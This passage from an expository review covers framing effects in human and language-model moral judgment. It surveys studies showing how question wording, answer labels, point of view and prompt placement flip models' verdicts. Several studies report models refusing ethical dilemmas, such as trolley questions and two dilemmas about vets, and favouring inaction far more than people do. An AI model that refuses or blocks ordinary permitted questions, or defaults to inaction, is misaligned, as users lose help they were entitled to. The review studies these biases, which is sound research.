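then Bayes' rule implies that a listener should think *C* more likely after hearing "A" than after hearing "B":

*P*(*C* | "A") > *P*(*C* | "B").

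Suppose half of all treatments are worse than usual, and doctors quote the death rate rather than the survival rate for 60% of those and 30% of the others. A patient who hears a death rate should then think there is a 67% chance that the treatment is worse than usual, compared with 36% for a patient who hears a survival rate.

Speakers do seem to choose their words in this way. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a black-and-white die six times and describe the result. When each colour came up three times, 83% of participants said that black had come up three times out of six if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected. Earlier experiments by McKenzie and Nelson found the same tendency when people described medical treatments, and listeners could accurately infer the usual rate from the speaker's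 wording. A patient who prefers a treatment with "80% survival" to one with "20% mortality" may therefore be reasoning quite well.

The evidence is more limited for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie fully described both programmes to people, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. *Speakers' choice of frame in binary choice* (van Buiten and Keren, 2009) likewise found that people who recommend an option they prefer mostly describe it in positive terms.

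By Bayes' rule, if half of all speakers favour the sure programme, hearing "saved" raises the probability that this speaker does to 63%, and hearing "die" lowers it to 27%. The difference is large, but the speaker's preference matters to the listener only if the speaker knows something the listener does not. Participants are told to treat the problem's figures as exact scientific estimates, so there is little more for a speaker to know. Sher and McKenzie's participants also tended to describe the gamble as a chance of people being saved and a chance of people dying, whichever programme they preferred, whereas each version of the original problem uses only one of these descriptions. Sher and McKenzie write that "we do not know" whether leaked information explains such cases.

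The psychologist David Mandel suggested another way the descriptions could differ in meaning. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which would make the sure programme better in the first version and worse in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Each of their participants answered two such problems, one about lives saved and one about deaths. If people were reading the numbers this way, wording should have had the same effect on both problems, but it had a weaker effect on the second, where answers moved towards those that the opposite wording had produced. Experts, who presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact, should also have been less affected, but they were not.

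If the information account is right, a shift in judgment is an error when the listener knows an experimenter assigned the words at random, but not when the listener has reason to think the speaker chose them. The account therefore predicts that telling participants about the random assignment will remove the effect, at least in those who understand why it matters.

### Which thoughts come first

Another possibility is that people consider only a few things before they decide, and the wording influences which ones. The most developed model of this kind, in *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making* (Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, 2014), describes someone who can imagine only a handful of possible outcomes. If outcomes came to mind as often as they happen, this person would regularly overlook rare disasters. In Russian roulette, with a 1/6 chance of death,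 they would need to imagine 51 rounds to be 99.99% sure of refusing to play.

Lieder and colleagues show that it is better to imagine each outcome *o* with a probability *q* that also reflects how good or bad it is:

*q*(*o*) ∝ *p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*)|,

where *p* is the real probability of the outcome and *u* its utility. The person then counts the good outcomes against the bad ones. In Russian roulette, death comes to mind almost immediately, and a single imagined round is enough. The price is that people will overestimate how common extreme events are. In an experiment with 100 participants, they did so for lethal events such as murder but not for headaches or trips to the cinema, although the extreme events on the list also tended to be rare ones.

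This account cannot explain the disease problem if every life counts equally. Compared with the sure programme, the gamble saves 400 more people with probability 1/3 and 200 fewer with probability 2/3. Probability times the size of the difference is about 133 in both cases, so someone who imagines one outcome will favour the gamble half the time under either wording.

Lieder and colleagues obtain framing effects by adding a utility function based on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. A gain of *o* is worth *o*^0.85, and a loss of the same size is worth −*o*^0.95. If these values are applied to lives instead of dollars, the model predicts that someone who imagines one outcome will choose the gamble 44% of the time in the "saved" version and 52% in the "die" version. People's actual choices shift in the same direction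 but much more, from 28% to 78%.

The shift comes from the model's assumption that the person treats "saved" as a gain and "die" as a loss, not from the sampling. Imagining more outcomes would even widen the gap between the two wordings, because the person's choices would follow the two utility curves more closely.

A simpler version of the idea replaces these curves with the assumption that words bring related thoughts to mind. *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* provides some support for this. Participants who read about gains listed arguments for the sure option earlier and more often than those who read about losses, and this difference statistically mediated the effect of wording on choice.

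If the wording only affects people's first thoughts, further thought should weaken its influence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first disease-type problem rose from 45 to 77 seconds, but the effect of wording did not shrink. This counts against the view that haste causes framing effects, although people may have used the extra time to come up with more thoughts like their first ones.

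On the sampling account, a change in judgment caused by wording is an error compared with a full weighing of the case, though it may be an error worth making if a full weighing takes too long. But that defence requires a reason why wording should affect which considerations come to mind. Lieder and colleagues explain why extreme outcomes should come to mind first, but a death is equally extreme whether or not the description mentions it, so their explanation doesn't provide that reason.

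### Rules that respond to cues

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that people make many moral judgments with simple rules of thumb. Sunstein emphasises the mistakes these rules cause in situations they don't suit, while Gigerenzer emphasises how well they can work in situations they do. Such a rule depends on only one or two features of a case. If one of those features is a word used to describe the case, changing that word can change the verdict even when the facts stay the same.

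When little is at stake, a sensible person may judge an action only by whether its description contains the word "kill" and accept an occasional mistake. The wording can then change their judgment, even though it still does not affect which strategy they choose.

This account predicts that judgments will shift when a description includes or omits a rule's trigger. As predicted, in Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley experiments, which McDonald and colleagues cite, more people agreed to act when the options were described in terms of saving people than in terms of killing them. The trigger can also be a physical detail. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated Push worse than Drop (an average of 5.3 versus 4.5), although both involve using one person's death to save five. The facts of the two cases differ, so this is not purely an effect of wording, but it suggests that physical contact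 prompts a harsher judgment.

That contact also affected whether people endorsed a principle that does not mention it. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than doing so as a side effect, so it gives no reason to distinguish Push from Drop. Among the non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Push and 50% after seeing Drop.

Stored verdicts may also explain the order effects. Levine and colleagues include precedent among their shortcuts, and someone who has just judged one trolley case can use that verdict as a precedent for the next. When Push came first, 45% of participants gave both cases the same rating, compared with 24% when Switch came first. Reusing a verdict saves effort and is reasonable if the cases are alike. But someone who thinks that pushing a man differs morally from diverting a boxcar has no reason to give up that view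 because Push came first. To explain why ratings of Switch changed so much more than ratings of Push, we must also assume that people hold firmer views about pushing.

It is less clear which rule would produce the disease result. "Never accept certain deaths" would produce it if the word "die" triggers the rule and "saved" does not, but it is easy to invent such a rule once the answer is known. A more independent test is whether the wording effect is smaller when lives are at risk, as it should be if people rely on verbal cues to save effort. In McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis, before the correction for unpublished studies, the effect was 0.51 standard deviations in scenarios that put lives at risk and 0.43 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result does not support the effort-saving explanation, but it is not strong evidence against it, because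 the lives were imaginary and participants lost nothing by answering carelessly.

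## How inconsistent are the moral judgments of language models?

Wording can change people's moral judgments a lot, as in the disease problem, or hardly at all. To show that language models are less consistent than people, researchers must ask both the same questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) ran three such comparisons in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The other experiments below tested only models, but covered more models or a wider range of changes.

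### Doing nothing and saying no

In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 cases to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models had to either advise someone on the decision in each case or answer as a person would. Thirteen cases set a moral rule against cost-benefit reasoning. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as when someone decides whether to save water in a drought.

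The models were more altruistic than people in the group cases. In the other thirteen cases, they had a stronger omission bias than people and usually endorsed doing nothing. Dolan reports that they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A model that simply followed rules would recommend acting whenever a rule required it, so rule-following does not explain their preference for doing nothing.

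Study 2 used 474 new participants and several logically equivalent versions of each dilemma. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models also had a yes-no bias towards "no", which people lacked. Both biases appeared again in Study 3, which used 491 participants and everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers who was in the wrong in a quarrel. Cheung and colleagues asked about doing something in one version of each conflict and about not doing it in the other. According to 404 Media, people's "yes" and "no" answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

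A modest bias towards one word is enough to produce gaps of this size. Suppose a model has no preference between helping and not helping but answers "no" 60% of the time. It will recommend helping in 40% of its answers to "Do you help?" and 60% of its answers to "Do you refuse to help?", a gap of 20 points.

The preference for inaction was even larger in questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

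These results come from a small set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues built 218 pairs, each containing two versions of a dilemma in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. They began with 680 ambiguous scenarios and had a model answer each one as a follower of each of five ethical theories. They kept a scenario only if at least one theory consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. This selection affects the results. On average, eight models answered "no" to both versions in 30% of the selected pairs, but in only about 17% of pairs drawn at random from the full pool.

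As with the questions about the doctor, a difference between the rates of double noes and double yeses is evidence of a bias. Google's small Gemma 3 12B answered "no" twice in 55% of pairs and "yes" twice in 1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 18% and 0.5%, and for the Chinese model GLM-4.6 they were 25% and 2%. These models clearly leaned towards either "no" or inaction, but the design cannot distinguish between the two. Double yeses were more common than double noes for xAI's Grok 4.3 (15% against 12%) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (23% against 6%).

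GPT-4o answered "no" twice in 6% of pairs and "yes" twice in 9%, although it was one of the models Cheung and colleagues tested. The two teams used different dilemmas and prompts, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o. Whatever the reason, a strong omission bias on one set of questions does not guarantee one on another. This is a problem for any theory that treats the bias as a fixed trait of a model.

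### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026) tested a simpler reversal in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposal to accept or reject. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. In separate runs, the model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and with "He should not rob the store". Each model answered each version 30 times.

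If every act is either right or wrong, a consistent model's rates of agreement with the two statements add up to 1, as with approving and opposing. But a model can also reject both statements without contradiction if it considers the act permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun had people read 198 responses, and only one contained this explanation.

Four small open-weight models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, for a total of 47%. Elkins and Chun call this negation blindness, meaning that the model reacts to the proposed act and overlooks the word "not". A general tendency to answer "disagree" would produce the same numbers.

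Neither explanation fits every case. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians, the small models always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun count this as another failure to process the negation, but the answers are consistent by their own criterion. A model that ignored "not" would have agreed with both statements, and a model with a strong bias towards "disagree" would have disagreed with the first at least some of the time.

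The eight American commercial models were close to consistent on average. Their rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" summed to 0.92, where consistent answers would sum to 1. But the average is close to 1 partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the robbery case, these models agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store and 2% of the time that he should not, a sum of 0.42. In the medical cases, the American and Chinese commercial models together agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time, a sum of 1.34.

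Of the 102 answers scored as support for the robbery, 39 did not really support it. Elkins and Chun found this by having two people read all 198 responses, including the reasoning each model gave after its decision. The reasoning contradicted the decision in 13% of all responses and in 32% of those from small models. The prompt did not specify what "disagree" applied to, so a model could have written it to condemn the robbery while formally rejecting the statement that condemned it. Based on the human readings, estimated support across all models was 34% after "should" and 26% after "should not". This shift is much smaller than the raw scores of the small models suggest, although pooling the models also lets opposite shifts cancel. Much of the apparent reversal may therefore come from how the models worded their answers rather than from what they judged to be right.

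Their most dramatic result, a 76-point swing in the small models, needs similar caution. It comes from comparing "He should rob the store" with "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". Besides a negation, the second sentence adds a sympathetic goal and a condition, which could reasonably change someone's judgment.

The largest gap between any two of Elkins and Chun's four wordings averaged 18 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model shifted more than chance would explain. The wording also affected how often two models gave the same verdict, which was 73% of the time after "should" and 59% after "should not".

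### Retelling the story

People who ask for advice tell their stories in different ways, though they rarely reverse a question word for word. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each of 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. They could also ask for more information. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all kept the core conflict.

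A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post. Surface edits, such as deleting a sentence or mentioning unusually warm weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while changes in point of view flipped 24.3%. The rate for point-of-view changes was 21.3% when the narrator dropped the forum's language and asked "Am I at fault?", and 27.3% when the post became a story about "the main person".

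Some verdicts would have changed without any edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare the flips after surface edits with the share of posts on which a model's three runs disagreed, which averaged 8.3%, and conclude that the edits add little beyond chance. This comparison understates the effect of the edits, because three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than one new run is to depart from their majority. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a new run will depart from the majority only a third to two-thirds as often as three runs disagree. For GPT-4.1, whose runs disagreed on 3.9% of posts, chance alone should then flip roughly 1% to 3% of verdicts, but surface edits flipped 7.3%. Surface edits do seem to matter, though much less than point of view.

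Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added a sentence meant to push the verdict one way. This flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man has seen his girlfriend get anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asks him to make her some tea, he questions whether she should have it, and she feels judged. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him, and Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic".

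Such a flip is harder to call a mistake. A man who feels no doubt after upsetting his girlfriend may be less considerate than one who has doubts, so the sentence gives some information about him. Another addition, "They've done this kind of thing before", gives a new fact about the other party. Changes in point of view are a less clear case. A third-person account describes the same events but no longer sounds like someone confessing to strangers. A listener might treat that impression as evidence, but it is hard to see why removing it should change about a quarter of all verdicts.

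The flips were concentrated in posts where a model was already unsure. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model for 15 verdicts on each of 200 original posts and calculated the normalized entropy,

NE = −(1/log *K*) Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *K* = 5 is the number of possible verdicts and *p*ₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict *k*. The measure is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. If 12 answers blame the other person and 3 blame no one, it is about 0.31. At a value of 0.05, an edit had a predicted 15% to 25% chance of flipping the verdict, depending on the model. At 0.4 the chance was 35% to 55%.

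When a model is almost evenly split, even a small bias can flip its judgment. Yet most flips were large changes, with 58% moving the narrator from blamed to blameless or the reverse.

### Changing the instructions

Oh and Demberg had found earlier that a model's moral choices can depend on how the options are labeled. They repeated an experiment in which Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The model chose each option about half the time when they were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", but when they were labeled "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer. Its apparent preferences, such as those between young and old or between passengers and pedestrians, almost entirely reversed.

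Oh and Demberg traced part of the problem to the original scenarios, which did not distribute features such as the victims' age evenly between the two labels. If elderly victims appear more often under one label, a model that favours that label will seem to show a preference based on age. Once they balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several features.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested larger changes to the instructions. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate field where developers usually put them, changed 22.5%. Removing the instructions changed 55%. In that test, a model received only the post and replied freely, and another model sorted its reply into one of the five verdicts.

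Part of the reason is that a verdict written after an explanation depends on that explanation, which usually mentions something on each side. Accordingly, the share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one rose from 15.2% to 20.5%. This does not explain why the system message pushed verdicts the other way, towards blaming one party alone.

Without the instructions, the task was different, and models that had acted as judges mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. They blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of replies, down from 38.2%, and 21% of replies to unedited posts contained no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call this dependence on the set-up "moral scaffolding" and conclude that models judge because the prompt asks them to, not by default. On that reading, many of the changes are not contradictions, because comforting the narrator does not imply that the narrator is blameless.

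Classification error also accounts for some of the 55%. Two people who sorted 100 of the free replies into the five verdicts agreed on 66%, and they agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions mattered more than anything else they changed. Their evidence is strong for removing the instructions but weak for rearranging them, which had about the same effect as changing the point of view. The tests of instructions also used a different sample, chosen so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable, so the tests of instructions used a larger share of posts on which verdicts flip easily. On the same posts, changing the point of view might well have flipped more verdicts than rearranging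 the instructions did.

The effect also varied between models. Moving the instructions into the system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7's, even though GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same.

### When a refusal looks like a moral view

A change in wording can also lead a model to answer a question it had refused. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, was more likely than GPT-4o to favour sacrificing one person to save several. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, or more inclined to cost-benefit reasoning. Their prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes-or-no answer and the number of deaths.

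Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test and varied the prompt, collecting 100 answers to each version. Of GPT-4o's responses to the original question, 14% were yes, 17% were no, 21% were refusals, and 48% discussed the dilemma without a clear answer, often after an apology. When Himmelreich replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", 99% of GPT-4o's responses were yes. GPT-4o-mini, which also does not reason before answering, answered yes every time, even to the original prompt.

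Himmelreich attributes the low rate of yes answers to safety training, which makes the model less likely to tell a user to do something that will kill someone. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because GPT-4o also said yes 100% of the time when the prompt described the scenario instead of naming it, apparently while still asking "Should I pull the lever?" The request for advice seems to have caused refusals only when the prompt named a famous problem without describing it.

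"Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are also different questions, since someone may think that pulling the lever is allowed without thinking that they should do it. A change in a model's judgment between these two questions is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than a change when "Case 1" is replaced with "(A)".

In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. GPT-4o never said yes to this under any of the four prompts. o3-mini refused to answer the original question 86% of the time and o3 55%. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini said yes 71% of the time and o3 43%. The reasoning models therefore endorsed pushing more often than GPT-4o, so part of the original finding held. But GPT-4o-mini complicates the comparison, because it called pushing permissible 92% of the time but almost never said that the user should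 do it. It also said yes to the lever question when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", which makes it doubtful that its answers express any moral view.

Himmelreich also found, by accident, that a model's answers to the same question can change within days. He sent the original trolley question to the same version of GPT-4o on 5 March and 14 March 2026, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%. Pfeffer and colleagues had earlier found 41.5%. OpenAI may have changed a safety filter or some other software around the model. So if two wordings are tested on different days, a difference in the answers could have nothing to do with the wording.

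### How far the judgments moved

The table collects these measurements. Its rows use different scales, so a larger number in one row does not always mean a less consistent model. The exact figures are a poor guide to current systems because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have since replaced all of their models listed here, and Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 are several generations old. But the judgments of Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are among the newest models in the table, still changed.

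| What changed | Models | How far judgments moved |
|---|---|---|
| Question reversed, everyday dilemmas (Cheung and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 | Gap between "yes" and "no" of 9.8 to 33.7 points, against 4.6 in people |
| Outcome of doing nothing reversed (Lee and colleagues) | 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3 | "No" to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs, "yes" to both in 0.5% to 23% |
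| "Should" became "should not" (Elkins and Chun) | Four small open-weight models | Apparent support for the act rose from 24% to 77% |
| The same change | Eight American commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From 25% to 34% |
| The same change | Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.6 | From 37% to 21% |
| Surface details (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5-72B | 7.5% of verdicts flipped |
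| Persuasive sentence added | The same four | 10.8% |
| Point of view | The same four | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | The same four | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | The same four | 22.5% |
| Instructions removed | The same four | 55% |
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)" (Oh and Demberg) | Llama 2 7B | Preferences almost entirely reversed |
| "Should I?" became "Is it morally permissible?", trolley (Himmelreich) | GPT-4o | "Yes" rose from 14% to 99% |
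| The same change, footbridge | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o3 | "Yes" stayed at 0% in GPT-4o and rose from 7% to 92%, 2% to 53% and 5% to 9% in the others |

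## Does the moral judgment change, or only the form of the answer?

These measurements all record changes in models' answers. A model may change its answer because it has judged the case differently, or because it favors a particular word, letter or position regardless of the case. A theory of moral strategies could explain the first kind of change but not the second.

Huang designed a study to separate changes in the moral judgment from changes in the form of the answer. In each of its 20 dilemmas, one course of action follows a moral rule and the other follows cost-benefit reasoning. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, most of them at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. Each request started a new conversation. The story in each dilemma stayed the same while the question and the permitted answers varied. Some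 models refused to answer two dilemmas about vets, so the main results come from the other 18.

The aim was to measure a model's stance separately from its response-form bias. The stance is how strongly the model favours one course of action, estimated across many equivalent forms of the question. Response-form bias is a tendency, independent of the stance, to choose an answer because of its wording, position or label, or because it is the affirmative answer.

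### Measuring the stance with ratings

To estimate the stance without any yes-or-no answers, Huang asked models to rate each course of action on a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The question used "acceptable", "right" or "should", and high numbers meant approval in half the versions and disapproval in the other half. With two courses to rate, this makes 24 versions per dilemma. After converting all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the stance is

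θ = (average rating of the cost-benefit course) − (average rating of the rule course).

Suppose cost-benefit reasoning favors the doctor helping the patient to die. A model that rates helping at 0.7 and refusing at 0.4 has a stance of 0.3 (0.7 − 0.4). A stance of 1 is complete support for helping, −1 is complete support for refusing, and 0 is a tie.

Ratings also change slightly with how the question is asked. On the 2-unit scale, the typical spread between versions of the same question was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35.

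The ratings can also reveal a real moral disagreement. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99 in favour of the cost-benefit course, while every other configuration opposed it, averaging about −0.7. Gemini rated the course acceptable both when high numbers meant acceptable and when low numbers did, and it chose the same course when it answered in its own words.

### Reversing the question and the order of the answers

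For the yes-or-no questions, Huang paired "Do you approve?" with "Do you oppose?" Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model favours the cost-benefit course when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" is. Two simple combinations separate the stance from the bias:

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

A preference for answering "no" lowers *p*₊ and raises *p*₋, so it tends to cancel in *z*, the estimate of the stance. A preference for helping raises both probabilities, so it tends to cancel in *b*, the estimate of the preference for answering "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative).

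Suppose a model answers yes to "Do you approve of the doctor helping?" 20% of the time, and no to "Do you oppose the doctor helping?" 90% of the time. Then *p*₊ = 0.2 and *p*₋ = 0.9, which gives *z* = 0.1 and *b* = −0.7. The answers to the first question alone suggest that the model is against helping, while the answers to the second alone suggest that it is strongly in favour. Together, they suggest a slight preference for helping and a strong tendency to answer "no". A model with the same preference but without that tendency would favour helping 55% of the time under both questions.

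However, *b* does not show what causes the pull. When the prompt says "Answer only with yes or no", a preference for whichever option comes last looks the same as a preference for the word "no". Huang therefore repeated the pairs with "no" printed first. The effect of the word is the average of *b* under the two orders, and the effect of position is half the difference:

*b*(word) = ½ [*b*(yes first) + *b*(no first)]

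*b*(position) = ½ [*b*(yes first) − *b*(no first)].

The largest contrast in the study was −0.91, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off and "yes" printed first. A preference for the word "no" contributed −0.70, and a preference for the last option contributed −0.21. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the contrast was −0.74, with −0.40 from the word and −0.33 from position. When "no" is printed first, Haiku's two preferences nearly cancel and the contrast is only about −0.07, so a study that used only that order would have found almost no yes-no bias.

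The order of two words in the instructions doesn't affect whether a doctor should help a patient, so the position effect is hard to see as a moral judgment. The word effect is less clear, because answering "no" also rejects the proposal in the question. A model might answer "no" twice because it tends to avoid endorsing anything, or because it neither approves nor opposes the proposal.

### Replacing the words with letters

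To test whether models favour a word or the verdict it expresses, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. A typical prompt asked "Do you approve?" and told the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Huang independently varied whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which letter meant yes, and which option came first. Averaging over the eight combinations cancels any preference for a letter, a position or a course of action.

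The remaining effect is verdict attachment, a preference for answering yes or no regardless of the question. A consistent model answers yes half the time on average, because if it answers yes to "approve", it answers no to "oppose". Verdict attachment is twice the share of yes answers, minus 1, so it is 0 for a consistent model and 1 for a model that always answers yes.

The table gives results for six models with reasoning off. Negative numbers mean a bias towards "no", the last option or the negative verdict.

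| Model | Yes-no contrast, "yes" first | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Verdict attachment, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
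| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was close to zero. If the model had said no twice out of neutrality or reluctance, it would also have chosen the letter that meant no, and the score would have been strongly negative. It did choose B too often, whatever B meant (−0.40). Huang also used "I do" and "I do not" as labels and reversed their meanings in some prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 still leaned towards "I do not" (−0.39). In these models, then, most of the yes-no bias is a tendency to choose particular words and positions.

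GPT-5.6-Luna shows the opposite pattern. Its yes-no contrast is too small to distinguish from zero, so it would appear to be one of the least biased models on an ordinary test with reversed questions. But with letters as labels, it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, which gives a verdict attachment of +0.42. The result was similar with the labels 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

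Huang interprets this as a preference for affirming. The question may instead change the judgment. "Do you oppose?" may call up objections and "Do you approve?" may call up reasons in favour, much as the wording of the disease problem may affect what people think of first. The model would then tend to affirm both questions, and its verdict attachment would be positive. The letters do not show which explanation is correct.

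Under either explanation, Luna should also say yes to both questions, because "yes" is an affirmative answer too, but it did not. A bias against the word "yes" could cancel the effect, but Luna leaned towards the label "I do" (+0.29), which suggests no general bias against affirmative words. The attachment may instead depend on how the question is set up. In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question so that "yes" favoured the other course, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and its yes-no contrast grew from −0.08 to −0.35.

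The same rewriting strengthened Haiku's contrast from −0.74 to −0.94. Sonnet 5's verdict attachment changed from +0.26 to −0.10 when plus and minus signs replaced the letters. These biases therefore depend on how the question is asked as well as on the model. Even so, 20 of the 23 configurations had at least one clear response-form bias after correction for multiple comparisons, and newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

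### Why the bias appears in close cases

The averages in the table hide large differences between dilemmas. To describe these, Huang used a model with two more quantities, *m* and *s*:

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to 50%. The offset *m* is how far the form of the question moves the model along the stance scale, in one direction for *p*₊ and in the other for *p*₋. The width *s* describes how decisive the model is. If *s* is small, even a slight lean makes the model choose the same course nearly every time.

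The values *m* = −0.4 and *s* = 0.3 are not far from the estimates for Haiku 4.5 (−0.42 and 0.38). With these values, a close case with θ = 0.1 gives *p*₊ = σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 and *p*₋ = σ(1.67) ≈ 0.84. The split between the two forms is *b* = −0.57, and the model usually favours a different course when the question is reversed. In a clear case with θ = 0.9, the probabilities are about 0.84 and 0.99, so *b* is only −0.15 and the model favours the same course either way. The offset is the same in both cases but has much less effect when the stance is strong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit this pattern, since edits to a story mostly flipped verdicts that were already uncertain.

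Larger biases in close cases are not evidence that a model saves effort on them, because the formula produces the same pattern with a constant offset and no term for effort. A resource-rational agent might also show this pattern. When two options are almost equally good, a wrong choice loses little, so the agent might decide by a cue that takes little effort to use.

The formula also shows why a small average bias can be misleading. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off had an estimated word offset of −0.03, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close enough for a bias to show, which is fairly good evidence that the offset is small. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but only three dilemmas were that close for it. Its fitted curve suggests a substantial pull towards "no" that its firm views on the other dilemmas mostly hid, although the estimate is rough with only three close cases.

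The formula gives the same probabilities whether the word "oppose" changes the model's judgment by *m* or leaves the judgment unchanged and only biases the answer. The case for a stable judgment therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the experiments with labels.

### Decisions in the model's own words

The other main evidence comes from removing the fixed answers. Huang used twelve versions of a request that asked models to say in their own words what they would do. A separate judge model then classified each response as favouring the cost-benefit course, favouring the rule, or making no clear commitment.

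This moves the risk of bias from the first model to the judge, so Huang used two judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. When both found a commitment, they always agreed on its direction. Swapping the order of the judge's options, or replacing its labels with neutral ones, did not reverse any decision. Huang also classified 120 difficult responses by hand without seeing the judges' answers. He and the judges almost always agreed on the direction of a commitment, but they agreed less often on whether there was one.

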